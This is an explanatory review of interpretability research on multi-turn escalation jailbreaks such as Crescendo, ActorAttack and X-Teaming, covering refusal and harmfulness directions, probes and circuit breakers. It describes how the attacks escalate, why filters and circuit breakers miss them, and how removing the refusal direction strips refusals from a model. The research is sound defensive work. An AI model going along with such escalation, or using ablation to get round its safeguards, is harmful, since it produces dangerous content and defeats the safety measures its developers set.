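# How a language model's harmfulness and refusal signals change turn by turn in escalation jailbreaks

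## Escalation attacks and how a model's internal state is measured

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the models usually refuse direct ones. In an escalation jailbreak, the user asks a series of questions that each look harmless on their own but move gradually closer to the goal, until the model writes something it would have refused to write if asked directly. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a successful attack often needs only three or four turns.

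As a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to appear when the content is harmful or when the model is about to refuse. Researchers measure these patterns at every turn to try to find out whether the model still registers harm as the conversation escalates, and whether and when its tendency to refuse fades. This requires access to the model's weights, so they study open models, most of them small. Several of the main studies use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest models studied have 70 billion.

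Reading the messages alone gives a poorer view of an escalation attack than also measuring the model's internal state. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, points out that no single message in such an attack exposes the full aim, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may have nothing to catch. In the survey's own experiments, how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps mattered more than extra context or queries, which suggests that length alone does not explain the attacks' success.

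### Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming

Three attacks recur in the measurements. The simplest, Crescendo, opens with an innocuous question and moves towards the goal in small steps that build on the model's own replies (Russinovich and Salem, 2025, *Crescendo*). When Russinovich and Salem deleted the sentence that had the strongest effect on the model, the success rate stayed high, so the attack does not depend on any single step.

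ActorAttack comes at the harmful subject sideways. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, have a language model map out "actors" connected with the subject, which may be people but also books, media or social movements. The questions then start from one of these actors and work towards the forbidden material. (Later versions of the paper call the attack ActorBreaker.)

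*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses several cooperating language models to carry out escalation attacks. One plans the whole conversation in advance, another conducts it, and others score the replies and revise questions that fail.

Studies usually measure all three attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having obtained the harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that several of the internal-state studies also use, Rahman and colleagues list 60% for Crescendo, 79% for ActorAttack and 85.5% for X-Teaming. The judge is normally another language model, and it makes mistakes. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that automated scoring did not always match their definition of success, so they carried out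 by hand the five attacks they studied in depth. Any comparison of "successful" with "failed" conversations may therefore include some that are mislabeled.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network processes the result for each token separately. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, also known as an "activation" or "representation".

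Measuring the hidden state at each turn is worthwhile because attention draws on the whole conversation so far. The hidden state at the end of the fifth message can therefore contain information from the first, and the same words can produce different hidden states depending on what came before them.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each layer produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. A conversation of a thousand tokens therefore produces about 32,000 hidden states, or some 131 million numbers. Researchers analyze only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to specify which layers and token positions they used.

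Some of the most useful positions are special markers that the chat template adds to every message, not tokens the user typed. They show where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. One marker closes the user's turn after the last word of the message, and further markers usually open the assistant's turn. At that point the model has read the entire request but written nothing, so these markers are an obvious place to look for signs of the coming reply.

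### How to find a direction

A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. To find one, researchers collect two groups of inputs that differ in that property and compare their hidden states at a chosen layer and token position.

If the harmful examples are about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, a comparison of the two groups will reflect chemistry as well as harm. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, guard against this by pairing 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on matching topics. The protection comes from matching the topics. Calculating the differences pair by pair adds none, because their average is exactly the same as the difference between the two groups' averages.

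Studies differ widely in which layers they measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct because harmful and benign states generally separate better in later layers. For a version of the model hardened with a defence called circuit breakers, they use layer 20, where the defence acts. Husieva and Alvarez sample eight layers in each model and report the median. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure every layer in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. The scale of hidden states changes from layer to layer, so a reading of 2 at layer 12 is not equivalent to a reading of 2 at the final layer.

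Token positions fall into two groups, the last token of the user's own text and the template markers after it. Husieva and Alvarez read harmfulness from the user's last token and the outcome of the attack from the end-of-turn marker.

With these choices made, the arithmetic is short. Let μ be the average hidden state of the harmful group and ν that of the harmless group. Then

r = μ − ν

is the difference in means. Dividing r by its own length gives a direction of length 1, written r̂. For a hidden state h_t at turn t, the projection is the dot product

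p_t = h_t · r̂,

a single number for how far the state lies along the direction. The change from p_t to the next turn's value is one meaning of drift. Another is the distance that the whole hidden state moves between turns, whatever the direction.

### The refusal direction

Much of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model. They computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every template token after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction. They then tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and looked for the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

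Removing a direction means subtracting from each hidden state its component along r̂:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂.

Arditi and colleagues removed the vector at all layers and tokens, then tested 100 harmful instructions that the models had almost always refused before. The models now refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

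These interventions are why the result was taken so seriously. A correlation between a direction and refusal could have many causes, but here changing the models' internal state along one direction changed their behavior.

The refusal direction was computed from instructions grouped by whether they were harmful, rather than by whether the model refused them. A model that works properly refuses nearly all harmful instructions and nearly none of the harmless ones, so this contrast alone cannot separate harm from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) later found a separate harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction. In the comments under a LessWrong post on the paper, one of the researchers called the name "refusal direction" "mainly a functional description", since pushing a model along it produces refusals. Similar labels can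 also refer to quite different calculations. Husieva and Alvarez use "refusal-related" for the difference between successful and failed attacks, which they describe as a proxy.

Measuring a single direction at a single position may also miss a good deal, so a low reading on the refusal direction at the last marker doesn't show what is happening elsewhere in the model. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed refusal across layers and tokens and found a sparse pattern, earlier in the computation, that often persists when an attack has suppressed the refusal signal at the end. *HARC* (2026) retrains models to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together at positions in both the prompt and the reply.

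### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average harmful state was (4, 3) and the average harmless state was (1, −1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8).

The harmful average projects to 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 and the harmless average to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The midpoint is 2.3, so a simple rule would classify states that project above 2.3 as harmful and those below it as harmless.

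Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) at one turn of a conversation and (1, 0.5) at the next. The projections are 2.0 and 1.0, both on the harmless side of the midpoint. The projection has dropped by 1.0, a fifth of the distance between the two averages, so on this measure the state has moved clearly away from harm.

Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of the hidden state, so it depends only on the angle between the state and the direction. It is 2.0 / 2.24 = 0.89 for (2, 1) and 1.0 / 1.12 = 0.89 for (1, 0.5). The second state is half as long as the first but points the same way, so the projection halves while the cosine similarity stays the same.

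Cosine also depends on the choice of origin. If we subtract the point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 1), from both states, their cosines become −0.60 and −0.82, and the drift is visible again. The projection drops by 1.0 with or without this subtraction. So a report that "alignment with the refusal direction stayed constant" means little unless the reader knows which quantity the researchers computed and whether they centred the states first.

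A state can also move a long way without changing its projection. The distance from (2, 1) to (6, −2) is 5, the same as from the harmless average to the harmful one. Yet both points project to 2.0, because the movement is at right angles to the direction. Drift measured by projection is therefore 0, even though drift measured by total distance is 5. With thousands of dimensions there is far more room for sideways movement, and a change of topic can easily cause it.

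### Probes and AUROC

Researchers can also train a probe instead of using a direction. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a label, such as harmful or benign. A linear probe amounts to a direction with a threshold, while a probe built from a small neural network can draw a curved boundary. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained neural-network probes on the replies in 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single-turn exchanges, and the probes correctly classified more than 99% of the held-out tokens.

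Scores like that apply to the kinds of inputs the probe was trained on. In *Latent Adversarial Detection*, Kulkarni (2026) trained probes on artificial multi-turn conversations, where they worked well, and then tested them on real ones from a public collection. The probes flagged 99.1% of the benign real conversations as attacks. Similarly, a "benign region", the part of hidden-state space where a model's states for ordinary harmless inputs lie, depends on which inputs researchers choose as ordinary. A long conversation may produce states far from those of all the chosen inputs for reasons unrelated to harm.

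Many studies report the AUROC to show how well a projection or a probe separates two groups. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three harmful turns have projections of 4.1, 2.6 and 1.9, and two benign turns have 2.2 and 0.3, the harmful turn scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

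Subtracting 1.5 from all five scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because it depends only on their order. The AUROC can rise while the harmful scores fall, if the benign scores fall faster. Harmfulness can therefore become easier to separate while the harmfulness projection goes down in the same conversations, which may explain part of the apparent disagreement between studies.

### Three things called turn-by-turn measurement

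Studies that follow a model "turn by turn" do at least three different things.

Some studies measure the model's hidden state at each new user turn. Kulkarni feeds the model everything up to a given user message, records the hidden state at the last token, and repeats this for the next message. Husieva and Alvarez do much the same, and also run the current message without its history to see how much of the signal comes from the context. *NeuroFilter* (2026) subtracts the previous turn's state from the current one and calls the result activation velocity. These methods all show how the state changes over the conversation, but the text also changes at every step, so a jump may reflect a new subject instead of a change in how the model treats the old one. Kulkarni proposes subtracting the change found in benign conversations on the same topics, but leaves that to future work.

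Other work measures hidden states while the model is writing its reply. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks them token by token in jailbroken models. At the end of the prompt, these states often overlap with those for benign requests, but they drift towards the harmful region as the reply continues. The shift happens almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 steps in Llama-2-7B. A measurement at the end of the prompt would therefore miss many attacks that one taken forty tokens into the reply would detect.

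Bullwinkel and colleagues take the final harmful reply of a finished conversation and run the model on it again with different amounts of the preceding history. At k = 1 the input contains only the last question and the reply, at k = 2 it also includes the exchange before that, and so on back to the start. Because the reply's wording is fixed, any difference in the model's hidden states for the reply must come from the history, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the other two methods offer. However, k counts how many exchanges are included, working back from the end of the conversation. If the reply looks less harmful at k = 4 than at k = 1, that does not show that a harm signal was present in the first turn and had faded by the fourth.

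*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) also traces conversations as trajectories, but through the space of a separate text-embedding model. These trajectories capture how the wording changes and do not directly measure the internal state of the model under attack. Classifiers in the study could tell successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991, almost entirely because successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. After the researchers cut the conversations to equal length, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The same problem can affect measurements of hidden-state paths, which also grow longer with every turn.

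### Four views

From measurements of these kinds researchers have arrived at four views of what happens inside a model during an escalation attack:

- The final answer looks harmless to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that, with the conversation in front of it, the harmful reply produces hidden states closer to those of benign text.
- Harmfulness stays visible while refusal separates from it. In the data of Husieva and Alvarez, harmful conversations become easier to tell from benign ones as the turns go by, and the direction that does this is only weakly related to whether the attack succeeds.
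- The refusal signal drops early and stays low, which is what Li and colleagues see when they project the hidden states at successive turns onto the refusal direction.
- The path of the internal state matters more than its position. For Kulkarni the telling sign is how far the state travels over the conversation, and *NeuroFilter* likewise tracks its movement from one turn to the next.

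## The view that the final answer looks harmless to the model

On this view, an escalation attack succeeds because the model's hidden states stay in the region typical of benign text, even as it writes the harmful answer. No request is explicitly harmful, so the model answers each one, and its answer becomes context for the next. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything the model needs to write the harmful answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a Microsoft team that includes two of Crescendo's inventors, proposed this as a possible explanation, and their experiments are the best evidence for it.

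The research began with the question of why Crescendo often gets past the circuit breakers defence, which stops most single-turn jailbreaks by acting on the model's hidden states. Crescendo probably succeeds because the hidden states during the attack differ from the ones the defence learned to block.

### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to start its answer with a refusal. If an attack gets the model past that start, the model can still write the harmful text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore target the model's hidden states while it writes harmful text, whatever the prompt.

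The method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write. The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations, a collection of questions for testing whether models refuse too readily, and, for Llama-3, some examples of proper refusals. The researchers then retrain a copy of the model while keeping the original frozen for comparison. On the harmful set, they minimize the rerouting loss

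L_s = ReLU(cos(h_orig, h_new)),

where h_orig and h_new are the hidden states of the original and the retrained model for the same text, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. If the two states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.8, the loss is 0.8 and training pushes them apart. Once they are at right angles the cosine is 0 and so is the loss. Pushing them further, to a cosine of −0.3, brings no extra benefit.

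On the retain set, the researchers minimize the distance between the two states,

L_r = ‖h_orig − h_new‖,

so that the model goes on handling harmless text as before. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the weight on rerouting starts at 10 and falls to 5 during training, while the weight on retaining rises from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and the whole procedure takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

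When the retrained model begins to write something harmful, its hidden states shift in a direction that doesn't help it continue, and the output usually becomes gibberish. Average attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions. Zou and colleagues claim this only for single-turn conversations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that more than half of their automated Crescendo attacks still worked.

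### Re-reading one reply with more or less history

Bullwinkel and colleagues manually ran five Crescendo conversations against the model with circuit breakers. The goals were instructions for an incendiary weapon, a recipe for an illegal drug, a phishing email, a post promoting self-harm and instructions for modifying a firearm. When asked for these directly, the model refused four and answered the other with gibberish, but it eventually complied in all five conversations.

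The researchers then ran the final reply through the hardened model and the original one with the last k exchanges in context. For each token of the reply, a probe decides whether the hidden state looks harmful or benign, and the result is a share:

S(k) = (reply tokens classed as harmful with the last k exchanges in context) / (all reply tokens).

If the reply has 200 tokens and the probe classes 150 of them as harmful at k = 1 and 40 at k = 3, the share falls from 75% to 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

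The probes' training examples came from Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker and retain sets, so "harmful" here means "more like the first set than the second". Each probe has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. On held-out tokens, the original model's probe scored 0.997 and the hardened model's probe scored 0.999.

Bullwinkel and colleagues split the data at random by token, so tokens from the same reply can end up in both the training and test sets. The scores therefore show that the probes can classify new tokens, but they are weaker evidence about how well the probes handle entirely new replies.

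### What the history does to the reading

In both models, the share of harmful tokens tends to fall as k grows. The drop is usually sharp from k = 1 to k = 2 and smaller after that. When the whole conversation is in context, the reply's tokens lie closer to the benign set than to the harmful one.

So most of the effect comes from the exchange immediately before the harmful reply. In a conversation that escalates steadily, this is normally the closest of the earlier exchanges to the forbidden subject, yet adding it lowers the harmful share. If the probe simply responded to dangerous subject matter anywhere in the context, adding this exchange should raise the share.

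The firearm conversation doesn't show the usual sharp drop. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the circuit breaker set may contain little like it, in which case the probe would be unreliable for this conversation at any k.

They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the hardened model, the harmful and benign sets form separate clusters, and the reply's tokens mostly overlap with the benign cluster when the full conversation precedes them. In the original model, the two sets barely separate, and the reply's tokens lie only slightly closer to the benign one. The two plotted components account for only 6.7% of the variance in that model, so most of the evidence about the original model comes from the probe, which uses all 4,096 numbers.

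Three further tests look for the part of the conversation that matters.

In the first, the researchers replaced the history with the direct request and kept the same reply. The harmful share rose considerably in every case. This is probably their most persuasive result, because only the text before the reply changed.

In the second, they packed the whole history, including the model's own earlier replies, into one long user message. The share of harmful tokens was almost the same as for the real conversation, so the markers that show who is speaking seem to make little difference, and the model does not appear to treat its own earlier statements as special. The attack also still worked on the hardened model in four of the five cases. Using a single message isn't a practical shortcut, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies.

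In the fifth case, again the firearm conversation, the hardened model refused the single-message version. Putting the history into one message generally leaves the probe's reading of the final reply almost unchanged, but here it turned compliance into refusal. This is only one case, but it suggests that something the probe does not measure can determine whether the model complies.

In the third test, the researchers kept the user's messages but masked the model's earlier replies, so that the final reply could not draw on them. In some conversations, such as the one about the illegal drug, the harmful share went up, which suggests that the model's earlier replies had helped make the final one look benign. In others the share hardly changed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages were the main reason the final reply looked benign.

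### Similar findings from other measurements

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) had found something similar in single-turn jailbreaks a year earlier. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, they tested 25 types of jailbreak, from role-play to strings of meaningless characters, on four chat models, using 352 harmful requests. To get a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with similar wording, and took the difference in means between the two versions. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the model's hidden states as it read each prompt.

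For a plain harmful request, the similarity rises steeply towards the end of the instruction. When a successful jailbreak is added, the similarity at that point is clearly lower in most of the models. The reduction is largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

But the size of the reduction did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks was one of the two jailbreak types that lowered the reading most, but it succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play jailbreak lowered the reading less and succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen 14B. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the harmfulness reading may not be the only way a jailbreak can succeed.

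In the published version of their paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) added three Llama models and a causal experiment. For each jailbreak type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between the model's hidden states for a request with the jailbreak and without it. They then subtracted one type's vector while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, and the model refused nearly all of them. On Vicuna 13B, only 2.3% still worked.

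They then removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors and tried again. If jailbreaks work partly by lowering the harmfulness reading, the trimmed vectors should be worse at undoing them, and they were:

| Model | Jailbreaks still working, full vector | Jailbreaks still working, harmfulness direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% |
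| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |

With a random vector of the same length, 66% of the jailbreaks kept working on Vicuna 13B and 85% on Llama 3 8B, so even the trimmed vectors did more than add noise. In most of the models, lowering the harmfulness reading seems to be an important part of how these jailbreaks work, though other things contribute too. Lowering it hardly seems to matter in MPT 7B.

Two things limit how far this supports the account of Crescendo. Ball and colleagues did not study multi-turn attacks, and they warn that these may work quite differently. Their harmfulness vector may also capture refusal as much as harm, because adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, and they mainly measured at the tag that closes the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the instruction instead, the reductions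 were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

A different internal signal, measured in real Crescendo attacks, gives this view some support. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) used a detector that pairs the user's text with the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure", and computes the gradient, meaning how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. For openly unsafe requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient tends to point in a characteristic direction, and the detector scores a text by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

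Researchers scored how unsafe the user's messages looked in 149 successful Crescendo attacks and in 2,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. With each message scored alone, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart was 0.50, no better than guessing. With three messages scored at a time, it fell to 0.31, so the attacks mostly scored as less unsafe than the ordinary chats. For jailbreak conversations written by people, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.76.

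This fits the view that successful Crescendo requests look benign to the model. But Sheta and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on the same messages, and it ranked the attacks even lower, with an AUROC of 0.14 for single messages. A low score may therefore only reflect how mild the messages are. The detector's input also leaves out the model's replies, where most of the harmful content appears. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector performed close to chance even on the attacks written by people, so its scores may not be informative outside one model family.

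### What the probe may be responding to

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track some difference between the training examples and Crescendo conversations other than how the model itself represents harm. An uncensored model wrote one of the two training sets, while the other mixes ordinary instruction-following with refusals, so a probe could separate them partly by style rather than by harmfulness.

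*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to tell malicious prompts from benign ones had largely learned how malicious prompts are phrased. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data of the same kind as their training data, but much less accurate on new collections of malicious prompts. The accuracy of one probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5% to 29.0%. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of malicious prompts with innocent content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed most of these prompts as malicious. When the researchers reworded the innocent versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

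Phrasing cannot fully explain the Crescendo results, because the final reply has the same wording at every k. But the phrasing of the context does change, and attention carries information from the context into the reply's hidden states. The direct requests are blunt commands to write something forbidden, much like the requests in the circuit breaker set. The last question of a Crescendo conversation can be very different. In one of the five conversations, it is five words long and makes little sense without the earlier turns. A probe sensitive to the style of the preceding request could give a higher reading for the direct request without detecting any more harm.

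However, there is evidence that a probe of this design can detect harm well enough to be useful. Zou and colleagues trained one with the same layer sizes on the same two sets, and used it to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct whenever the probe flagged any token of its reply as harmful. Average attack success over five test conditions fell from 32.6% to 6.8%. The conditions included attacks that were not in the probe's training data, which suggests that it learned more than the style of that data. The tests were all single-turn, though, so they do not show that the probe still works when a conversation precedes the reply.

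Context length could also affect the probe's reading, since the input gets longer as k increases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did badly on long ones. One of their probe designs raised too many false alarms on long inputs, the opposite of the fall that Bullwinkel and colleagues report. So length can distort a probe's reading, but it's unclear whether it would lower this one.

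In the single-message test, the reading stays low even though the whole history sits in one user message. The turn markers therefore cannot be the cause of the sharp drop from k = 1 to k = 2, although that step also changes the input from single-turn, the format the probes learned from, to multi-turn. Length and subject matter remain possible causes, because the single message contains just as much text on the same subject.

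A simple control would separate these two explanations by placing harmless filler turns of matching length before the direct request and the same harmful reply. If the harmful share fell just as far, length would be enough to explain the drop. Husieva and Alvarez use such filler turns when measuring user messages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't make this comparison. They also don't report how the result for a harmless reply changes as the conversation before it gets longer.

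### One reply, and only successful attacks

The proposed explanation is that the model starts in the benign region and stays there at every turn. But the researchers measured only the last reply, not the hidden states at the second or third turn as the model was answering. To track changes during the conversation, they would have to measure each reply, or each request, with only the turns before it in context.

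The choice to measure reply tokens also matters. A model writing a harmful reply has already begun to comply, so a benign reading at that stage may have little to do with its state when it started to answer. Husieva and Alvarez raise this objection. They measure the user's messages instead and find that harmful conversations become easier to distinguish over successive turns.

All five conversations are also successful attacks, so there are no failed ones to compare them with. If the harmful share fell just as sharply in conversations where the model eventually refused, the fall could not explain why the others succeeded. Five conversations with one type of attack, on two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, are a small basis for a general account.

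Choosing only successful attacks also skews the hardened model's results. Its training moved the hidden states for the circuit breaker set away from their original directions and kept those for the retain set in place. A probe that separates the two sets at layer 20 is therefore largely detecting whether the circuit breakers have been triggered. In a successful attack they have not, because triggering them would have turned the reply into gibberish. The selection therefore almost guarantees a low harmful share when the full conversation is in context. The researchers could not have known in advance that the same words look harmful after a direct request, and this finding helps to explain why the defence fails against Crescendo.

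The original model is the better test of the general claim because it has no circuit breakers, and its harmful share falls in much the same way. However, the hardened model wrote the five replies, and the original model only processed them afterwards.

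## The view that harmfulness stays visible while refusal separates from it

On this view, a model's hidden states still mark the request as harmful when the model complies, and the attack works because that signal no longer leads to a refusal. The idea comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied single-turn prompts and found the harmfulness and refusal signals at different tokens. In September 2026, Husieva and Alvarez applied the same method to escalation attacks. They measured the signals in the user's messages, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues had measured the model's reply.

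### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that models refused harmful instructions much less often when the chat template markers after the instruction were removed. A model has already processed the whole request by its last word, so refusal seemed to form afterwards, at the markers.

They therefore compared the hidden states at the last token of the instruction with those at the last marker, using plain instructions without any jailbreak. Harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered gave two reference clusters. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. A harmful instruction that the model answered should lie near the refused harmful ones if hidden states group by harm, and near the answered harmless ones if they group by behavior.

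At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, while at the last marker they lay closer to the one that matched what the model did. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighboring tokens and found that both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

Another possible explanation is that the model misjudged these instructions, so that by the last marker it treated the harmful ones as harmless and answered them. In that case, both positions would encode harmfulness, but the judgment encoded at the marker would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that clustering cannot rule this out, so they also ran experiments that change the hidden states.

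### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues showed that adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless instructions made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them. Adding the refusal direction also makes them refuse, so the refusal rate alone cannot show that the two directions do different things.

To tell them apart, the researchers added a question after each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. This reverses the usual link between harm and wording, because a model that registers harm now has to answer with a word of agreement. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

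| Instruction | Change to the hidden states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

The last row is the most informative, because adding the refusal direction to a harmful request flips the answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should only make "Certainly" more likely. The direction seems to push the model towards the words it normally uses to decline, whatever those words mean in context. But answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it, so the test is better evidence about refusal words than about refusal itself.

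In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but pushing the model along the harmfulness direction still makes it refuse. Later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another, so a low cosine does not show that harmfulness has no influence on refusal. The same caution applies to the multi-turn results, where much of the argument relies on a low cosine.

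Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar split between refusing and judging harm in the open model OLMo-3-7B. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged, with a score of 0.73 against 0.75. When Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the hidden states between matched requests, refusal responded to a single harm-related direction and to little else in the model's wider representation of right and wrong.

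### What happens to the two signals in single-turn jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues also scored jailbreak prompts by how much closer each prompt's hidden state was to one reference cluster than to the other. At the last marker, the scores shifted overall towards the cluster of answered instructions. At the last token of the instruction, some types of jailbreak still scored as clearly harmful. Harmfulness can therefore stay visible when refusal is missing, but only in some types of jailbreak.

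The researchers used this to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a prompt by the cluster its hidden state falls into at the last token of the instruction. It was 75% accurate on persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal also changed little after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Both results suggest that the signal can persist when refusal fails. The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so a single harmfulness direction is an average that may fit some categories poorly.

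### How Husieva and Alvarez measured escalation attacks

Husieva and Alvarez tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it against Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. GPT-4o wrote the attacker's messages. Each attack tried every goal 20 times, with up to 10 turns per attempt, so the 100 harmful training goals produced about 2,000 conversations for each attack and model. When the model refuses, Crescendo deletes that turn from the conversation and tries again. The histories that the researchers measured therefore contain few refusals, even if the model refused several times.

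They computed the directions from topic-matched pairs of harmful and benign goals and tested them on 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another collection. They chose the harmful test goals by using a moderation tool to find the most harmful candidates, then keeping only those relatively unlike the training goals in the same category. A direction that merely fitted the training goals would do badly on this test.

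At each turn, they gave the model the conversation in one of four forms:

- Full context includes everything up to and including the current message.
- No context includes only the current message.
- Neutral context states the original goal outright after a series of harmless filler turns, as many as in a real attack.
- Compressed context puts the whole conversation into a single user message.

Comparing full context with no context shows how much the history adds, and comparing full with compressed context shows how much the turn structure matters. The comparison with neutral context is harder to interpret because both the history and the last message change. A fifth condition that puts the attack's own last message after the filler turns would help.

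The researchers computed four directions, each a difference in means:

| Direction | Groups compared | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Harmful and benign goals, each presented alone | Last token of the user's message |
| Depth-matched control | The same goals after harmless filler turns | Last token of the user's message |
| Final-turn | Last turns of attacks and of benign conversations | Last token of the user's message |
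| Outcome | Last turns of successful and failed attacks | End-of-turn marker |

They scored the model's final reply from 0 to 1 with a published grading rubric and counted the attack as successful if the score was 0.5 or higher. Each conversation therefore has one outcome label, with no record of whether the model refused at any particular turn.

They then projected the hidden states from the early, middle and late parts of the test conversations onto each direction and computed the AUROC separately for each stage.

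### What they found

The AUROC was much higher in the middle and late turns than in the early ones. The increase was clearest for Crescendo and ActorAttack, and for the final-turn direction. Harmful and benign conversations separated best in the middle and later layers.

Full context generally gave the highest AUROC. Removing the history or compressing it into one message usually lowered AUROC, so the signal doesn't come only from the current message. Splitting the conversation into turns also seems to matter here, although it made almost no difference to Bullwinkel and colleagues' readings of the model's reply.

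The final-turn directions differed between attacks, with low to moderate cosine similarities. The Crescendo and ActorAttack directions were the most similar, while X-Teaming's had little in common with either. Each direction usually worked best on the attack it came from and worked to some extent on the others, but transfer involving X-Teaming was weakest.

Husieva and Alvarez take this to mean that different attacks follow different paths through a broader region of harmful states. But a direction that captured only harm should be nearly the same whichever attack produced the conversations, so these directions probably also capture the wording of each attack's messages.

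The harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the outcome direction, which also varied more between models and attacks. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the model's representation of harm becomes clearer as the conversation goes on, and that escalation attacks do not succeed by suppressing it. They attribute success to something else, probably related to refusal.

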